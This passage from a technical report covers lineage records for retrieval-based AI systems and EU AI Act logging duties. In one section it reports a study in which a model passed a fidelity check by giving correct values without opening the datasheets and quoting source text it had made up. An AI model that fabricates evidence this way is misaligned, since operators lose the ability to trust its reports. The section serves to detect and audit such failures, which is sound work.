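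Retrievers also work differently from linkage programs. A linkage program can leave a record unmatched, while a retriever that returns the ten best chunks will return ten even if none of them is about the right company. Its similarity scores aren't probabilities, and most questions and chunks lack the well-defined fields needed to estimate $m$ and $u$. Many linkage methods, including that of Robach and colleagues, match each record to at most one other, but a question may need several chunks.

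The results about bias apply only when people combine many answers. For someone who asks one question, a false match replaces the answer with another company's or another year's figure rather than shrinking it by a predictable fraction, and no correction can recover the right figure.

Wrong matches are easier to check in documents than in old hospital records. Researchers who link those records often can't find out who the patients really were, but an operator who has kept the original file can open it and read the company's name and the year on the page.

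## What a lineage record must contain to expose failures

An operator who doubts an answer can check it against the original file only if they know which version to open and where on the page to look. A lineage record stores this information by linking the answer to regions of the original pages and recording every processing step and software version in between.

Several published systems keep part of such a record. The full record proposed below combines their fields with others that follow from the failures described so far. It is untested as a whole.

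### What to store

*ReqGenX* (2026) describes a working system that rewrites old software specifications and traces its output back to the source document. The system stores details with each chunk, including the file, section and section title, and links each generated item to its chunk. The paper doesn't present this as a complete solution for industry. The listed fields locate text by section, which isn't precise enough to find one wrong digit in a large table.

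*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends locating prose by character position, tables by row, column and header path, and figures by image coordinates. Tables need image coordinates as well, because a reference such as "row valves, column 2025" only locates a cell in the parser's grid. If the parser swapped the headers, that reference leads to the wrong place on the page.

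The same paper advises recording the source version separately from the extraction version, because they change independently. A company may issue a corrected report, or the operator may run a new parser on the old report.

The table lists a full set of fields. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file gets a different code.

| What to store | Entry for the invented page | What existing software provides |
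|---|---|---|
| File hash and document version | 7c1e…, final report | Any program can calculate the hash, but a person may have to enter the version |
| Page, and coordinates of each block and cell | Page 14, with 1,840 at 200–240 across | Citation services often give pages, and parsers such as MinerU give block positions |
| Image of the region | The table with its title and headers | Jha's checking system stores one |
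| Parser, version and settings | Parser 2.3, OCR off | The operator knows them, unless a hosted service hides them |
| Fidelity score and method | 0.96, rebuild and compare | Nothing, unless the operator adds a check |
| Header path and unit of each value | Revenue, 2025, thousands of euros | Some table tools join nested headers |
| Chunk boundaries and chunker version | Characters 8,210 to 11,410 | A chunker can easily store them |
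| Company and date, with the source of each | 2025, from the column header | Some chunkers copy headings, which may be wrong |
| Search results and scores | Chunk 88, ranked first | OpenAI's service returns scores and file names |
| Model, prompt and answer | The full text of each | Ordinary logs |
| Evidence for each claim | The valves row and the title | Anthropic's citations link to extracted sentences |

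Existing tools cover the end of the chain better than the beginning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes typical logs as covering inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. An operator can use these logs to reconstruct what the model received, but not where on the page it came from. The W3C's PROV standard can express every link in the chain, but the designer must choose which fields to record.

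The record should also include how the system obtained some entries. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, prompts models to give the coordinates of their evidence on page images. The record should distinguish these model-generated coordinates, which can be wrong, from positions stored in a PDF.

Corrections need a similar note. *From OCR to Analysis* (2026) proposes storing the original text beside the corrected text, along with the position, the source of the change, and optionally a confidence score and review status. In its example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74 and no human approval. If the system kept only "Madison", nobody could tell that a model had supplied the name.

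*TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence in an answer to come with a passage copied exactly from a tool's output, which software can check character by character. The model also labels the relation between the sentence and the passage, for example as a quotation or an inference. An inference must quote the facts it depends on, so inferring "1.84 million euros" would require quoting both the figure and the unit.

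A model may not follow such a rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that links eligibility decisions to clauses of British law. If the model omits a citation or gives an invalid one, the software looks for the clause with the most similar meaning. The record should mark such a link as inferred because it is less reliable.

### Which field exposes which failure

The next table pairs each failure with a field and a check. Experiments support some of these checks, such as the second reading, but most of the table is deduced from how each failure arises.

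| Failure | Field that exposes it | Check to run | Who can run it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File never imported | File hashes | Compare the source folder with the index | Operator's software | Files missing from the folder too |
| Digit misread | Region image | Read the cell again | Different software or a reviewer | Errors that both readings share |
| Text invented by a model | Region image and parser name | Look for the words with conventional OCR | Software, then a reviewer | Invented text where the page is illegible |
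| Line or row skipped | Coordinates of blocks and cells | Look for print outside the recorded boxes | Software with the page image | Skipped text inside a box |
| Headers swapped or shifted | Coordinates of headers and cells | Test whether headers line up with values | Software, without the page | Swaps with matching false coordinates |
| Strikethrough lost | Region image | Look at the region | Reviewer | Every case that nobody opens |
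| Unit lost | Unit and chunk boundaries | Flag amounts whose evidence has no unit | Software | A unit taken from the wrong table |
| Exception cut off | Chunk boundaries | Read the text around the chunk | Reviewer | Exceptions elsewhere in the document |
| Wrong company or year | Labels and their sources | Compare the labels with the question | Software | Labels that were already wrong |
| Right chunk not retrieved | Search results | Search again by another method | Software or a reviewer | Evidence that the parser garbled or dropped |
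| Model misreports a chunk | Evidence for each claim | Run a groundedness check | Software | Errors in the chunk itself |
| Scanner altered the page | None | Compare the scan with the paper | Whoever holds the paper | Everything, if the paper is gone |

The operator's own software can do much of this work. An outside auditor who isn't allowed to read the documents could still compare file hashes and test whether headers line up with values, but only someone who can see the page can judge whether a digit is right.

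### Two wrong answers traced

The first example is the answer that valves earned 1.48 million euros in 2025. The parser has swapped the year headers. The claim links to chunk 88, and from there to the figure 1,480 in the valves row under "2025".

On the page, the 2025 figures occupy horizontal positions 200–240 and the 2024 figures occupy 300–340. The record lists 300–340 for the figure 1,480 but 200–240 for its supposed header, "2025". A program can compare the two ranges and flag the cell because they don't overlap. A merged header such as "Revenue" would pass because it extends over both its columns.

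This test works if the parser kept the true position of each header and made its mistake when it assembled the table. If a vision-language model wrote the headers in the wrong order and gave them matching coordinates, the test would miss the error. A reviewer would then have to check the stored image, which must include the headers to show that 2025 is printed above 1,840. The fidelity score wouldn't reveal the error either, since this table passes Jha's check.

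In the second case, the system answers that valves earned 1,840 euros. The parser read the title correctly, so the record gives the table's unit as thousands of euros. A program that multiplies 1,840 by that unit gets 1.84 million euros, which doesn't match the answer.

The title takes up characters 8,171 to 8,208 of the parsed text, but chunk 88 starts at 8,210, so it leaves the title out. The operator can fix this by adding titles to the chunks, without parsing the report again.

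If the parser had missed the title, the unit field would be blank. A program could flag the blank but not fill it in. To find the unit, a reviewer would need an image that extends beyond the table the parser found, so keeping the whole page is safer than keeping a tight crop.

### Finding every answer that used a faulty parser

An operator may also need to follow the links in the opposite direction. Suppose parser 2.3 turns out to misplace merged headers. If the operator has stored which chunks the model received for each answer, this query lists the answers at risk:

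```
SELECT DISTINCT answers.id, answers.question
FROM answers
JOIN inputs ON inputs.answer = answers.id
JOIN chunks ON chunks.id = inputs.chunk
WHERE chunks.parser = 'parser 2.3'
```

In an invented example, the faulty parser processed 400 files, and 1,800 of the system's 50,000 answers used at least one chunk from them. Reviewers could start with the 600 answers that cite such a chunk, but the other 1,200 also need checking because a model can use a chunk without citing it. The header paths would narrow the list to answers that used a table with merged headers.

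Even the full 1,800 would leave out some affected answers. If the parser wrote "Va1ves" and a keyword search missed the table, the system may have replied that it found no figure. The model never received the damaged chunk, so the lineage query can't find that answer. To find such answers, the operator would have to parse the 400 files again, repeat the questions users asked while the faulty copies were in the index, and check which ones now retrieve a chunk from these files.

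The operator must also keep the old chunks. If the corrected table replaces the damaged one under the same chunk number, an old answer of 1.48 million euros will link to a table with the right headers, and the parser's error will look like the model's.

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV records for similar queries. An auditor can find out which model version drafted part of an argument, which evidence supports it and which person approved it.

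Once the operator has the list, replacing the damaged tables and answering the questions again should work better than adding a warning, because models did poorly when errors were only marked. But someone may already have acted on an old answer, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) extends the chain beyond the output to the resulting decision, action and effect.

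### A model that never opened the document

A log of what a model opened can expose a failure that a check of its answers would miss. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon in which an AI agent looks up values in datasheets for electronic components, using tools to open a datasheet, search it and extract its tables.

During development, a Qwen model gave the right value for every test claim without opening a datasheet, and it made up the source text it quoted. A setting meant to enforce the answer format had prevented it from making tool calls. The fidelity check compared the values with the datasheet and passed them all. The absence of tool calls was visible only in the log.

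The model probably got the values from its instructions. Ye and Lin later found that their prompts leaked the correct answers, and these runs predate the fix. In a later test with no document, a newer Qwen model answered five claims and got none right, so memory seems a less likely explanation.

Ye and Lin then built a detector with two rules for runs that pass the fidelity check. It flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet, or navigated it without using either the text search or the table extractor. They tested the detector on three models and 25 claims about three components.

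The detector flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct values. Many of these runs repeat the same claims, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per claim, at 95% confidence. The detector also caught all 50 planted faults, but Ye and Lin created them by removing the tools that the rules check for. The result confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't show whether they catch other failures.

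Nobody has measured how well the detector catches an agent that opens the right page but misreads it. The rules don't check the extracted value, so an agent that used every tool but returned 1,480 instead of 1,840 would not trigger them.

Ye and Lin show the same weakness in a separate experiment, where they ran two models with tools that returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 runs the models gave eight answers, all wrong, and six of these came from runs with the wrong datasheet. The detector can't flag such runs because the agents used their tools normally. A lineage record would expose the substitution if it included the hash of the file the system actually opened.

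Ye and Lin also checked whether each quotation appeared in the intended datasheet. The check flagged all 11 runs that stored a quotation with the wrong datasheet. Five of those runs ended in a refusal to answer, so the check doesn't separate wrong answers from harmless refusals.

The logs were less useful for finding which step caused a failure. A set of fixed rules for identifying that step agreed with a human reviewer on 24 of 27 runs but caught only three of the six runs the reviewer considered faulty.

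### Storage, privacy and attention

Storage is probably the smallest burden. At 200 kilobytes per page image, a million pages take up 200 gigabytes, and the system stores each page once, however many answers use it. If each answer's record includes the text of ten 800-token chunks, at roughly four bytes per token, 100,000 answers add about 3.2 gigabytes. Storing chunk numbers instead would take much less space, but it works only if the old chunks remain available.

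Saving too little can limit later analysis. Ye and Lin wanted to rescore their 207 successful runs with a stricter method, but could do so for only 73 because the records for the rest contained the verdict without the extracted value. They also found that one model made more tool calls after an update to the tools. Without the tools' version in the record, the increase would have looked like a change in the model.

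Privacy is a harder problem because a lineage record for a medical question could link the name of the person who asked, the question and an image of a patient's file. The operator can reduce the risk by logging only the hash and coordinates and leaving the image in the original archive, under the archive's access rules. If the operator later has to delete the patient's file, they can still use the log to find which answers used it, but not to check whether those answers were right.

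Reviewers' time limits how much of the record anyone will use. Checking 1,000 answers at two minutes each takes 33 hours. If automatic checks flag 3% of them, reviewing the flagged answers takes one hour. Reviewing a random sample of 300 unflagged answers, of the kind record linkage researchers use, takes another ten hours, so an operator might do it once a quarter.

Ye and Lin recommend using such flags to send a run to a person rather than to block it automatically. The flags in their own service were badly designed. In three audited runs, the software couldn't find 17 of the 84 extracted values in the source document, but it raised no flag because it was set to do so only if the search itself crashed.

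Ye and Lin had detailed logs for 17 of the 126 jobs the service handled. No rule raised a flag in live use. A person reading a log found both of the silent failures in the paper, so storing the logs would have achieved little if nobody had read them.

Organisations may find it easier to store logs than to assign someone to read them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. The IAPP looks instead for a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

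### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. A system that answers investors' questions about annual reports probably isn't high-risk, but one that helps an agency decide on welfare benefits could be.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

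For other systems, the choice of data is largely open. aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they delete the logs after six months and later discover a parser fault, they can't use those logs to trace older answers.

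The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to cover software versions, third-party tools and the way components feed into each other. A provider would therefore normally describe the parser, but once for the whole system, not for each answer. The annex mentions provenance only for training data. Research has a similar emphasis. Hohensinner and colleagues, who reviewed 95 publications on provenance and related topics, describe the goal of tracing as linking a model's response to its training data.

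None of these provisions mentions page regions, extracted tables or retrieved chunks, so the Act doesn't explicitly require document-level lineage. A regulator could argue that Article 12 implicitly requires it for some uses. If a misread income figure could make someone lose a benefit, logs that can't link the decision to the page do little to help identify that risk. A provider could reply that the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and that its one detailed list doesn't include parsing.

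Technical standards may settle some of this. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but that neither standard was finished.

The logging and documentation duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

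The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of tools and components on the information it needs to comply. That could help a provider learn the version and settings of a hosted parser. But the rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, including widely used parsers such as Docling. Their code is public, so the provider can add the missing fields, but it has to do the work itself.

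The EU's AI Office handles enforcement for some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep any data needed to assess compliance, but such an order can't restore a page image the company has already deleted.
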